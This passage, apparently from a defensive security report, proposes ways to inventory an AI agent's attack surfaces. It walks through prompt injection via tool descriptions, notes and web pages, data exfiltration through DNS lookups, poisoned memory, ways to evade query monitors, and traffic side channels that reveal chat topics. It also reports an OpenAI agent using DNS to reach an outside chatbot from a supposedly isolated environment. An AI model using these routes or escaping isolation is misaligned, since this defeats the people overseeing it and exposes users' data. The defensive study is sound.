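The two failures are sometimes hard to tell apart. Azizi and colleagues tested a defense that discards tool outputs and gives the classifier only the facts a policy mentions, such as the destination of a request. The original attack never worked against it. They then put a false note next to the destination saying the address was approved, and on four of five models the defense allowed the request every time for at least one policy.

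They call this an adaptive attack because the attacker knew what the defense would keep. The replay test suggests a coverage gap instead. The same note would have done nothing in the tool output, which the classifier no longer reads, and their threat model gave the attacker control only of the tool output. Whether this counts as a gap depends on whether the defense promised to handle false notes in the facts it kept.

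When the software passed on only the address, without any note beside it, the attack's average success rate fell from 53% to zero. The researchers then used hostile addresses that contained the company's own domain name, and these still succeeded in 20% to 50% of cases. This was an adaptive attack, because the address was what the classifier was supposed to judge. A simple rule in ordinary code got every case right, which suggests that a model was the wrong tool for these policies.

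### How wide should a threat model be?

Eykholt and colleagues, as noted earlier, think that threat models in machine learning already give attackers too much, so trying to avoid gaps by including everything could make that problem worse. One of their examples is an attack on a system that detects improper access to hospital records. Even in the more modest version of the attack, the attacker had to know about nearly 25,000 access requests from a single week. They estimate that a doctor working every day would see about 140.

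Eykholt and colleagues also tested a simple monitor. Without it, a standard attack on a classifier with adversarial training found an error in all 100 trials, after about 21 queries on average. The monitor stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm if a new one closely resembled any of them. With it in place, the attack succeeded before the alarm in only 7 of 100 trials. They concede that a patient attacker could avoid detection by sending enough harmless pictures between attack queries, but this takes time and money, and a wrong guess about how many queries the monitor stores would expose them.

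In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could access in their systems. Each of the six most studied attacks was possible in some of these systems. But only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the inputs and the model, which the strongest attacks on classifiers require. Another 34.6% allowed weaker attacks, in which the attacker can submit inputs but can't see inside the model.

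Query limits also tended to be either very low or absent. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries and about 16% allowed unlimited ones, while under 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the attack papers in the comparison needed. The survey is from the spring and summer of 2023, so it is weak evidence about today's agents, which routinely read web pages and emails from strangers.

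These criticisms are mostly about what an attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets, while coverage gaps are mostly about which routes the attacker can use. A threat model can assume too much knowledge and too many attempts and still leave out routes, and the same two papers show signs of this. Grosse and colleagues note that researchers usually study a model by itself, although companies build models into larger systems, and that the real attack surface may be larger than their survey shows. Among respondents who said outsiders couldn't access their training data, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources, where a stranger might have tampered with it.

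The real incidents Eykholt and colleagues collected also tend to involve routes outside the model. In 2018, fraudsters in China used a modified phone to bypass the camera and feed synthetic faces into a facial recognition app. The email security company Proofpoint attached its spam model's scores to message headers, which let researchers gather enough examples to train a copy and practice attacks on it. Making the spam model more robust would not have removed the scores from the headers.

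So developers have reason to include many routes in the threat model and to be more realistic about the attacker's resources on each one. The AI model itself doesn't have to defend every route, since a query monitor, a network rule or a few lines of ordinary code may do it better. But wide coverage can make a system less usable. On one policy, the defense that kept only the relevant facts refused 68.7% of the actions it should have allowed, and few users would leave such a defense on.

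## How software security lists attack surfaces, and what the lists miss

To build a threat model with wide coverage, a developer needs a way to find the routes into and out of a system. Software engineers have worked on this for more than twenty years. They have developed ways to count the routes and written checklists of what could go wrong on each one. A few studies have measured how much people overlook when they use the checklists.

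### Counting opportunities instead of bugs

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (2003), Howard, Pincus and Wing judged a program's security by counting attack opportunities, meaning features that attackers are likely to use, whether or not anyone has found a fault in them. They preferred this to the common practice of counting known bugs or public warnings, because a bug count leaves out undiscovered bugs and treats a trivial bug like a dangerous one.

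Michael Howard of Microsoft had listed 17 such features of Windows, including open network connections, guest accounts and services that start by default. Each instance of a feature has a weight, and the weights add up to a score. For example, a service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights.

Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3. After the researchers followed a security checklist, with steps such as disabling services and removing unnecessary accounts, it scored 395.4. Windows 2000's score fell from 342.2 to 305.1. These scores fit experience, since Code Red, a worm that spread through the web server, hadn't affected machines set up according to the checklist.

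Removing opportunities for attack can protect against bugs that nobody knows about yet. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of the Sasser worm, which exploited a flaw in an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Windows Server 2003 restricted the interface to local administrators, so the worm didn't affect that version.

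The total score can mislead, because a system with many open connections and few guest accounts may score the same as one with the reverse. Howard and colleagues advise comparing one feature at a time, and only between versions of the same system.

Howard's list of 17 features was also incomplete. It left out scripting engines, which run small programs embedded in web pages and emails, so Pincus and Wing added three features to cover them. They also named others that were still missing, such as files that run automatically. Because the list came from the history of attacks on Windows, it was likely to leave out routes that nobody had used.

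### A metric based on entry and exit points

Manadhata and Wing tried Howard's method on Linux and found that it needed an expert to choose the features and weights. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) replaces the expert's list with definitions that a developer can apply to a program's code.

An entry point is a method (a named piece of code) that receives data from outside the program. A direct entry point gets the data straight from a user, a file or another program, while an indirect one gets it from another entry point. For example, the method that receives a login request is a direct entry point, and the method it calls to check the password is an indirect one. Exit points send data out, either directly or through another exit point.

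The metric also counts channels and untrusted data. Channels are the connections through which outsiders reach the program, such as network sockets. This meaning is narrower than the one used above for AI systems, where a tool's description is also a channel. Untrusted data are stored items that both the program and outsiders can use, such as files and cookies.

Each item contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. A method's damage potential depends on its privileges, because an attacker who takes over the method gains them. The effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first obtain. With M, C and I for the sets of methods, channels and data items, the attack surface measurement is three sums:

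( Σ damage/effort over M, Σ damage/effort over C, Σ damage/effort over I )

The seven items below belong to a hypothetical small file server. The numbers follow the scale that Manadhata and colleagues used for mail servers. "Root" is the account with full control of the machine.

| Item | Damage potential | Effort | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method that checks passwords: runs as root, open to anyone | 5 | 1 | 5.00 |
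| Method that writes the log: runs as root, needs a login | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Method that sends files: runs with the user's rights, needs a login | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Network socket open to anyone | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Local socket for logged-in users | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Settings file that only root can change | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Shared file that anyone can change | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The measurement is (7.67, 1.25, 1.20). The password check contributes most of the first sum because it has full privileges and anyone can call it. If the developer changes it to run with an ordinary user's rights, its ratio falls from 5 to 3 and the first sum falls to 5.67, even if nobody has found a bug in it.

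Manadhata and colleagues measured two real mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, each with about 33,000 lines of code.

| Server | Methods | Channels | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Courier | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

The calculation printed for Courier's methods, 56 × 5/1 + 31 × 5/3 + 142 × 3/3, equals 473.67, not 522.00, but Courier has the larger total either way. An administrator who worries about an attacker taking over the machine should therefore prefer Cyrus, while one who worries about open connections should prefer Courier.

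The choice of weights can decide a close comparison. The file-transfer servers ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD had 107 and 109 entry and exit points, respectively. ProFTPD had the smaller total for methods under one set of weights (349.7 against 444.6) but the larger total under another (1,785.3 against 1,672.1).

The counts were also too low because the researchers had no tool that could trace data through the code, so they left out most indirect entry points. They found channels and files by watching a default installation run, which can miss anything the program opens only in unusual circumstances. If the list for a 33,000-line mail server was incomplete, a list for a modern AI agent probably will be too.

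To check their categories, they looked at 202 observations from Microsoft's security bulletins. All 202 mentioned a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. This supports the categories for known attacks but is weak evidence that they cover all attacks, because a bulletin describes a fault in a particular piece of software and so will nearly always point to some code.

### STRIDE on a three-element system

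A count of entry points doesn't tell a developer what an attacker might do at each one. STRIDE, a technique from Microsoft, is a checklist for that. Its name stands for six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing:** pretending to be another user or program.
- **Tampering:** changing data or code without permission.
- **Repudiation:** denying an action one has taken.
- **Information disclosure:** obtaining private information.
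- **Denial of service:** making something unavailable to its users.
- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining rights one shouldn't have.

The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, such as between a user and a chat assistant over an encrypted connection. The type of each element in the diagram determines which threats to consider.

| Element | Threats to consider | Example of a question |
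| --- | --- | --- |
| User (external entity) | Spoofing, repudiation | Can someone else log in as this user? |
| Connection (data flow) | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Can anyone on the network learn what the user is discussing? |
| Assistant (process) | All six | Can a user get the assistant to act with an administrator's rights? |

That makes eleven combinations of element and threat. STRIDE's catalog breaks the threats down into more specific ones, and the analyst discards those that don't apply, such as threats that exploit weak encryption when there is no encryption. The analyst is supposed to write down the assumptions behind these decisions.

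A STRIDE analysis can only be as complete as its diagram. If the assistant also reads web pages and the analyst leaves them out of the diagram, the analysis won't cover threats from those pages.

### How much the analysts overlooked

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, tested STRIDE with 57 master's students in computer science. The students analyzed a system that news publishers use to produce and sell digital editions. Ten teams took part in the first two years. In the third year, four teams analyzed a version that already had login and access controls. The researchers compared the teams' reports with the threats in STRIDE's catalog that applied to the system.

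| Average result | First two years | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Applicable threats overlooked | 64% | 69% |

The figure of 1.8 per hour leaves out the time spent writing up the threats. With that time included, it falls to 0.9.

One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, while another found 8 of 60. Teams that rated the search as harder tended to find more threats, but teams that spent more hours did not. Most students thought the method was easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

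In the two categories with the most omissions, the researchers found no particular threat that teams consistently missed. This suggests that different teams missed different threats, so combining several independent lists should reduce the omissions.

The researchers counted a threat as valid only if it matched an entry in STRIDE's catalog, which limits their measure of completeness. A student who thought of a real threat outside the catalog would have received no credit for it, and the researchers could even have counted it as wrong. The 64% therefore measures how much of a known list the teams overlooked and doesn't cover threats missing from that list.

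These percentages can't be applied directly to professionals, because the students were new to the method and worked on one system for a course grade. But the students had three lectures of two and a half hours each, while most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had at most two hours of training in threat modeling. The results show that following a structured checklist doesn't guarantee a nearly complete list. The study didn't compare STRIDE with another method, so it can't show whether STRIDE is better or worse than the alternatives.

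STRIDE may have helped. Before using it, the third-year teams wrote superficial security requirements and assumed that users had logged in securely. Afterwards, they considered how the system should prove its identity to customers and what should happen if one protection failed. Some of the improvement may have come from doing the exercise twice.

### Assumptions that rule out threats

A full STRIDE analysis produces a long list of threats. If the teams in the first two years had examined every element separately, they would have had to consider 214 threats on average, which at their pace would have taken one analyst 7 to 26 working days. Analysts therefore look for reasons to leave threats out.

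*A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examines the reasons people gave. It draws on 640 written assumptions from 91 students and five experts, who had all analyzed a service that produces and delivers documents such as payslips.

Students and experts most often made assumptions to exclude a threat, which was the purpose of 58% of the students' assumptions and 74% of the experts' (28 of 38). The expert sample is small, but it doesn't suggest that experience makes people exclude less. The experts' assumptions seemed sounder. The researchers judged one of the 38 implausible, while about a quarter of the students made at least one implausible assumption.

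Analysts often wrote down an assumption without saying which threats it affected. In 70% of the students' assumptions and 58% of the experts', the writer only stated a supposed fact, such as that passwords are encrypted. If the fact turns out to be false, a colleague can't easily tell which threats to reconsider. The belief that the 2026 hacking tests had no internet access had this effect, because it made a whole group of dangers seem irrelevant.

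Only about 9% of the assumptions referred to what attackers could do or would want. One of the implausible assumptions was that delivery reports contain nothing useful to attackers, when they actually reveal who has received or read a document. The analyst had considered the contents of the message but not what someone could learn from its arrival.

### What a list of interfaces can't include

Even a complete list of entry points, exit points, channels and files would miss some attacks. Side-channel attacks use by-products of a computation, such as the time it takes, and Manadhata and colleagues say their metric doesn't cover them. Manadhata and Wing's formal version treats a run of a program as a sequence of actions and states and doesn't record how long each action took, so two runs that differ only in timing are the same run in the model.

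Paul Kocher showed in 1996 how much timing can reveal. In the encryption system RSA, a computer signs or decrypts a message y by calculating yˣ mod n, where x is the secret key and n is a public number. A simple program goes through the binary digits of x one at a time. It squares a running result for every digit and also multiplies it by y if the digit is 1. That multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others.

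An attacker records how long the computer takes to process many known messages. Once the attacker knows the first few digits of x, they can calculate for each message how long the next multiplication would take if the next digit were 1. If the messages with slow predicted multiplications also took longer overall, the digit is probably 1; otherwise it is probably 0. The attacker then repeats this for the next digit.

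A list of interfaces would include the message that goes in and the result that comes out, but not how long the calculation takes. Kocher suggested a defense now known as blinding, in which the program combines the message with a secret random number before the calculation and removes the number's effect afterwards, so the attacker can no longer predict the times. Blinding can prevent the attack without removing any of the program's original interfaces, so the attack surface metric would barely reflect the improvement.

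KRACK, an attack on Wi-Fi that Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017, used the radio connection, a channel that any inventory of attack surfaces would include. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. The third tells the phone to install a fresh encryption key. If the access point doesn't receive the phone's reply, it sends the third message again, and the phone installs the same key a second time.

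Reinstalling the key also resets the counter that is supposed to make the encryption of every packet different. An attacker who blocks the reply can therefore make the phone encrypt two packets with the same stream of bits, k. If the packets contain p₁ and p₂, the attacker sees c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, where ⊕ combines two bits into 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Then

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

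The key stream has disappeared, so an attacker who knows or can guess one packet can read the other.

Researchers had earlier proved that the exchange keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. KRACK doesn't contradict those proofs, because the attacker never learns the key, but the proofs didn't cover when a device should install the key. This was the same kind of coverage gap as the one in image certificates, where a true theorem covered less than its users needed.

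It also shows a difficulty with defining security by comparison with a specification. Howard and colleagues define vulnerabilities through the difference between a system's actual and intended behavior:

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

If the Wi-Fi standard defines the intended behavior, a phone that follows the standard has no vulnerability, even though KRACK works against that phone. This version of the attack failed against Windows and iOS devices because they departed from the standard by ignoring the repeated third message. The fix was to stop devices from resetting the counter when they receive a key they are already using.

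### Chat topics in encrypted traffic

A similar leak affects AI chat services. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that an eavesdropper on the network can often identify the topic of a user's conversation, even though the connection is encrypted. The STRIDE example included this threat, but many analysts would dismiss it because of the encryption.

The attacker only has to watch the traffic, as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi could. A language model writes its answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and most services send the tokens as they appear. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text but not its length:

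size of encrypted data = size of original data + C

Here C is a small constant. If C is 30 bytes, encrypted pieces of 34, 35 and 33 bytes contain 4, 5 and 3 bytes of data. The eavesdropper can also see when each piece arrives. TLS works as specified, so the coverage gap is in services that rely on it to keep the topic of a conversation private.

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as their sensitive topic. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about it, and sent each version 100 times to most of the 28 models they tested. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Extra spaces in the questions kept the services from reusing stored answers. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognize the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted data, and tested them on versions of the question that weren't in the training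 data.

Each attack's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. The score averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier gets 100%. The best attack scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. For most models, the sizes were enough without the timing.

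Real eavesdroppers would face far more unrelated conversations. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated precision with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For the same 17 models, they report 100% precision when the classifier finds 20% of the conversations on the topic.

That estimate is much less certain than it sounds. It follows from

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false alarm rate)

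Several models that had 100% precision at 20% recall had only 10.5% precision at 50% recall. The formula gives 10.5% if there was one false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, so the test seems to have included about that many. A precision of 100% then means there were no false alarms among those questions, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.13%. At that rate and 20% recall, precision would be about 1.5%. A flagged conversation would still be about 150 times as likely as a random one to concern the topic, which would help a government decide whom to watch more closely.

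The experiment also compared only one topic with random questions, so it doesn't show whether a classifier could distinguish, for example, money laundering from tax evasion. But the researchers expect that an attacker could do better by collecting more data or watching the same person over several conversations.

They tested three defenses on GPT-4o mini, hosted by Microsoft for the first defense and by OpenAI for the other two.

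| Defense | Attack score without it | Attack score with it | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Doesn't hide the timing |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Still shows the size and timing of each group |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically doubles or triples the traffic |

This model was unusually hard to protect. Grouping tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that test. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about four tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99% on them. McDonald and Bar Or think the random text probably makes the attack impractical for now, though a better classifier could change that. Sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate would give stronger protection but use more bandwidth and delay the answers.

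The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced defenses, while some others had declined or hadn't replied. All the main results predate these fixes, and the models are now old. But the leak comes from the way services send their answers, so a newer model would have it too unless its provider had added a defense.

Parts of the problem were already public. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) had shown that timing could reveal a conversation's topic and, in more restricted settings, the exact message. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University had used packet sizes to reconstruct assistants' answers, and Cloudflare had responded in March 2024 by adding random text to its own AI services. More than a year later, packet sizes alone still revealed the topic on most of the models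 McDonald and Bar Or tested.

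## How a lab could list a model's attack surfaces before deployment

A surface inventory is a written list of a system's channels that records which defense, if any, covers each one. Making the list forces a lab to decide how to handle each channel. For example, a provider that had listed the size of its encrypted packets would have had to decide what to do about it. The most useful entries are the channels with no defense, because each is a coverage gap that the lab can find before an attacker does.

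### A procedure in six steps

Much of the procedure below is ordinary security practice. The last column shows what it adds.

| Step | Established practice | Proposed here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Map the system | Modeling the system as it really runs | Covering its whole life, from training data to retirement |
| 2. List channels and actors | Entry points, exit points and outside attackers | Side channels, partners and the model itself on the same list |
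| 3. Record the defenses | Matching safeguards to threats | One row per channel, with the blanks left visible |
| 4. Decide about each blank | Testing, fixing or formally accepting a risk | Doing this for every blank before release |
| 5. Send one payload through all channels | A research method, used by Sakib and colleagues | Making it a release test |
| 6. Repeat | Reviewing the threat model after major changes | Reopening the list for every new feature |

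Before mapping the model's attack surfaces, the lab writes down what it wants to protect and what the system must never do. Microsoft recommends starting with assets because teams often under-protect abstract ones, such as users' trust in the system's answers.

The map needs to cover the model's whole life because the model's channels change over time. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. When staff start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review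 before moving to the next stage. A full map would also include partner testing and the model's retirement, since customers' tuned copies may keep running after the lab stops selling the original.

For the second step, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* lists six actors: the developer, the operator who deploys the agent, the user, other agents, suppliers, and the environment, meaning whoever can put text where the agent will read it. The 2026 test incidents are a reason to add partners and the model itself. Partners include early customers as well as testers. Anthropic gives some of these customers models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and in August it was still writing rules for them.

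An attack can pass through several parts of a system, so the team needs a rule for where to list it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots, lists each attack under the first boundary the attacker compromises. Suppose a robot reads a sign with malicious instructions and does something dangerous. If the camera read the sign correctly and the model obeyed it, the entry point is the robot's surroundings. If the attacker distorted the camera's image, the entry point is the sensor. The dangerous movement is the result in both cases and doesn't need its own row.

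Some of the inventory can come from a list of components. The April survey proposes an "agent bill of materials" that includes the model's version, the system prompt, each tool's version and permissions, and hashes, which are short codes that change if someone alters a file. With a hash of a tool's description, a lab could detect that the supplier had rewritten it after approval. But a list of components doesn't show every route between them, and it would leave out channels such as the timing of an answer.

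### A coding agent with nine blanks

Suppose a lab is about to release a coding agent that reads web pages, saves notes between sessions and connects to tools made by other companies. Business customers can fine-tune it. The lab's first inventory might look like this.

| Channel | Direction | Who could use it | Defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public text used for training | In | Anyone who publishes online | Data filter |
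| Training exercises from contractors | In | Contractors, or the model if an exercise has flaws | Automated review |
| Outside testers' networks | Out | The model | |
| The user's messages | In | The user | Refusal training, exchange classifier |
| One task spread over several accounts | In | A user with several accounts | |
| Web pages | In | Anyone who publishes online | Injection detector |
| Tool outputs | In | The tool's owner, or anyone whose text it returns | Injection detector |
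| Tool descriptions | In | The tool's owner | |
| Instruction files in a code project | In | Anyone who contributes to the project | |
| Notes from earlier sessions | In | Anyone whose text the agent has read before | |
| Connections to permitted websites | Out | Anyone with an account there | Allowlist, which checks only the domain |
| Name lookups | Out | Anyone who runs a domain | |
| Images and links in answers | Out | Anyone who runs a website | Link filter |
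| Size and timing of encrypted answers | Side channel | Anyone watching the network | |
| Fine-tuning data | In | The customer | Data screening, test of the tuned model |
| Training loss shown to the customer | Side channel | The customer | |
| Tuned copies that outlast the original | In | Their users | |

Name lookups are easy to leave off a list of attack surfaces. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address through a directory service called DNS. The lookup can carry information even if the computer never connects to the site. 日本時事新聞 reports that on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent used DNS to send questions to an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

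Nine blanks are a lot of work, so the team needs to decide which to work on first. To steal data with planted text, an attacker needs a way in and a way out. In this table, outsiders can plant text through five channels while the agent works (web pages, tool outputs, tool descriptions, instruction files and notes), and data can leave through three (permitted websites, name lookups, and images and links), for a total of 15 routes.

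Three of the 15 routes have no defense at either end. They start at tool descriptions, instruction files or notes, and all end at name lookups. Blocking name lookups would close these three routes and two others. The allowlist doesn't stop an attacker who has an account on a permitted website, so three more routes are open in practice. The lab should restrict accounts next.

The team might then make these decisions about the blanks.

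| Blank | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Outside testers' networks | Close: verify the isolation before every run |
| One task spread over several accounts | Reduce: compare requests across accounts, and accept the remaining risk in writing |
| Tool descriptions | Close in part: approve each description and reject later changes |
| Instruction files | Test |
| Notes from earlier sessions | Test |
| Name lookups | Close: let only the proxy make them, and only for permitted sites |
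| Size and timing of answers | Accept in writing |
| Training loss | Test whether less precise figures still help an attacker |
| Tuned copies | Close: retire them with the original |

A written acceptance of a risk should include the name of the person responsible, the reason and an expiry date. For the packet sizes, the lab might write that an eavesdropper could learn what a programmer is working on, and that the head of product accepts this risk until June because hiding the sizes would slow the answers. The team would reopen the decision if the lab started selling the agent to hospitals or law firms.

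Low likelihood alone isn't a good enough reason to leave an attack surface off the list. Microsoft points out that an event that occurs once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a widely used system. Microsoft ranks failures by severity and uses likelihood to choose the response. A rare but severe failure may go to a person for review, while a frequent one needs an automatic control.

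A new feature can change existing rows as well as add new ones. If the lab lets the agent send email, the new exit combines with the five ways in to make five more routes. If it lets colleagues share the agent's notes, text that one employee's agent reads can now influence everyone else's agents, even though no new channel has been added.

### Testing the list

For the fifth step, the team needs a harmless instruction whose effect is easy to detect, such as creating an empty file with an unusual name. It puts the same words in each channel and checks whether the file appears. If an attack never succeeds in n independent runs, its true success rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs per channel, or 1,500 for the five channels through which outsiders can plant text.

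Suppose the instruction succeeds in 4 of 300 attempts through web pages and 96 of 300 through tool descriptions. The injection detector scans web pages but not tool descriptions. Before extending it to tool descriptions, the team can apply the replay test by running the detector on the description that succeeded.

Instruction files need a different test action, because a project's instructions may legitimately include creating files. The test should use an action that those instructions could not legitimately include, such as opening a file of fake passwords.

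The test for notes needs two sessions, one to plant the instruction and a later one to measure its effect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a receipt containing hidden text and saves a note that a certain user's large refunds need no verification. Six weeks later, the agent follows the note and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Both sessions look routine in their logs. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that carry over between sessions.

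The team can test for leaks by giving the agent a unique fake password and having outsiders look for it. The search should cover everything a stranger could observe at each destination the agent is allowed to reach, including public counters like the ones in the Hugging Face attack.

The same attack text will work better in some channels than in others, so the team still has to search for the strongest attack on each one separately. Side channels don't involve sending text, so for those the team has to record the traffic and see what it can infer.

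### What the public catalogs offer

A lab can start from the catalogs of attacks on AI systems that several organizations publish, though those organizations made them for different purposes.

| Catalog | How it organizes attacks | Best use in an inventory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MITRE ATLAS | By the attacker's aims and techniques, with case studies | Checking whether known attacks have a row |
| OWASP's top ten for language models | By type of risk, such as prompt injection | A first check for common problems |
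| OWASP's top ten for agents | By type of risk, including poisoned memory and messages between agents | Finding channels that chat assistants lack |
| NIST AI 100-2 | By stage of the model's life and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge | Filling in the training stage and the actors |
| RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) | 38 ways to steal a model's weights | Adding theft by insiders, suppliers and intruders |

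MITRE is a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, and OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. MITRE's ATLAS is strong on attacks that have happened or that researchers have demonstrated, but weaker on channels that nobody has used yet.

The RAND catalog shows a large omission in the coding agent's table, which has no row for a bribed employee or a break-in at a data center. The team had started from what the agent reads and sends, so it overlooked attacks on the model's weights. RAND's list is the most thorough of the five on those attacks, but it helps little with the other rows, because someone can misuse an agent without stealing the model.

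A catalog of risk types can also hide differences between channels. The April survey compares two incidents that share the OWASP label "Insecure Plugin Design". In one, an email tool secretly copied users' messages to an outsider. In the other, a file in a code project could make GitHub Copilot run an attacker's code. A company would prevent the first by checking the tool before installing it, and the second by limiting what Copilot can do after reading an untrusted file. A team that ticked off the label after adding only one of these defenses would leave the other channel open.

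OWASP's lists are meant to highlight the most important risks, so they shouldn't be treated as full inventories. For highlighting risks, a short list that people remember may be better than a complete one. NIST's catalog comes closest to a map of attack surfaces because it covers both training and use, but it doesn't list the tools a particular agent has. The lab has to build its list from the system itself, then use the catalogs to look for omissions.

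### Which surfaces researchers have studied

Two surveys from 2026 counted research on each surface. The April survey placed 116 papers on a grid by layer and by when the attack takes effect. The seven layers are the underlying model, its reasoning, memory, tools, communication between agents, the supply of tools and software, and governance. An attack can take effect immediately, later in the same session, in a later session, or with no such limit, for example because it lies dormant in the weights. Some papers belong in more than one cell, so there are 144 placements.

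Immediate attacks account for 63 of the placements. Only nine placements (6.3%) fall in the six cells that combine the last three layers with the two slowest kinds of attack, although those cells make up 21% of the grid. Seven of the 28 cells contain no defense, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. One of the seven is for attacks that arrive through the supply of tools and software and take effect in a later session.

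These empty cells are weaker evidence than they seem. The survey includes only 18 papers on defenses, and if each covered one random cell, about 15 of the 28 cells would be empty. The search also left out most conference talks and company advisories, where much practical work appears, and one researcher assigned all the papers to cells. The survey doesn't measure severity, although it claims that the neglected cells hold the most severe threats.

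The August survey by Liu and colleagues covers robots controlled by AI models. It counts 58 attacks and 61 defenses on twelve surfaces, and a single attack or defense can count toward more than one. The table shows eight of the twelve surfaces.

| Surface | Attacks | Defenses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Actions, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
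| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Control of movement | 5 | 18 |
| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |

Three quarters of the defenses cover the point where the model's decision becomes an action. This makes sense if engineers don't fully trust the model and want a final check before the robot moves. But such a check may not detect a planted false memory if the next movement looks safe.

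The surveys differ on memory, which accounts for 25 of the 144 placements in the April survey but hardly appears in the work on robots. A company building robots therefore can't assume that anyone has tested the defenses for software agents on its kind of system. Both surveys found little work on communication between agents. Liu and colleagues caution that their counts measure researchers' attention, not risk. For an inventory, a low count mainly means the lab is unlikely to find a tested defense to borrow.

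### Estimating what nobody has listed

Even a careful team will leave out channels, and a method from biology called capture-recapture can estimate how many. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and release them. If half of a second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many bugs remain after several people have inspected a program.

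Suppose two teams list the coding agent's channels without talking to each other. The first finds 20, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 channels, so it seems to find about half of what exists. Since it found 15, there should be about 30:

N ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together, the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different channels out of an estimated 30, so about five remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of up to about 36 channels in total, so anywhere from none to about 11 could be unseen.

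The bigger problem is that the teams may share blind spots. Suppose the agent really has 45 channels, and 15 of them are side channels that neither team would think of. Among the other 30, the first team finds two thirds and the second finds half. The expected counts are still 20 and 15, with 10 in common, and the estimate is still 30. Having found 25 channels between them, the teams would think they had missed five when they had missed 20.

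This happens whenever the channels that are easy for one team are also easy for the other. Let p and q be the chances that the first and second team find a given channel, p̄ and q̄ the averages over all N channels, and c the covariance of p and q, which is positive when the two chances tend to be high for the same channels. The estimate then comes out near

N / (1 + c / (p̄q̄))

In the example, p̄ is 0.44, q̄ is 0.33 and c is 0.074, so the estimate is 45 / 1.5 = 30. The estimate is always too low when c is positive. If both teams work from the same OWASP list, c will probably be large, and the overlap will make their lists look more complete than they are.

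A lab can make c smaller by giving the teams different methods. One could read the code while the other watches the running system and studies past incidents. But both teams should cover the whole agent, because if each examined a different part, their lists would hardly overlap and the estimate would be too high. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one channel, since one team may list "web pages" where the other lists text, images and redirects separately.

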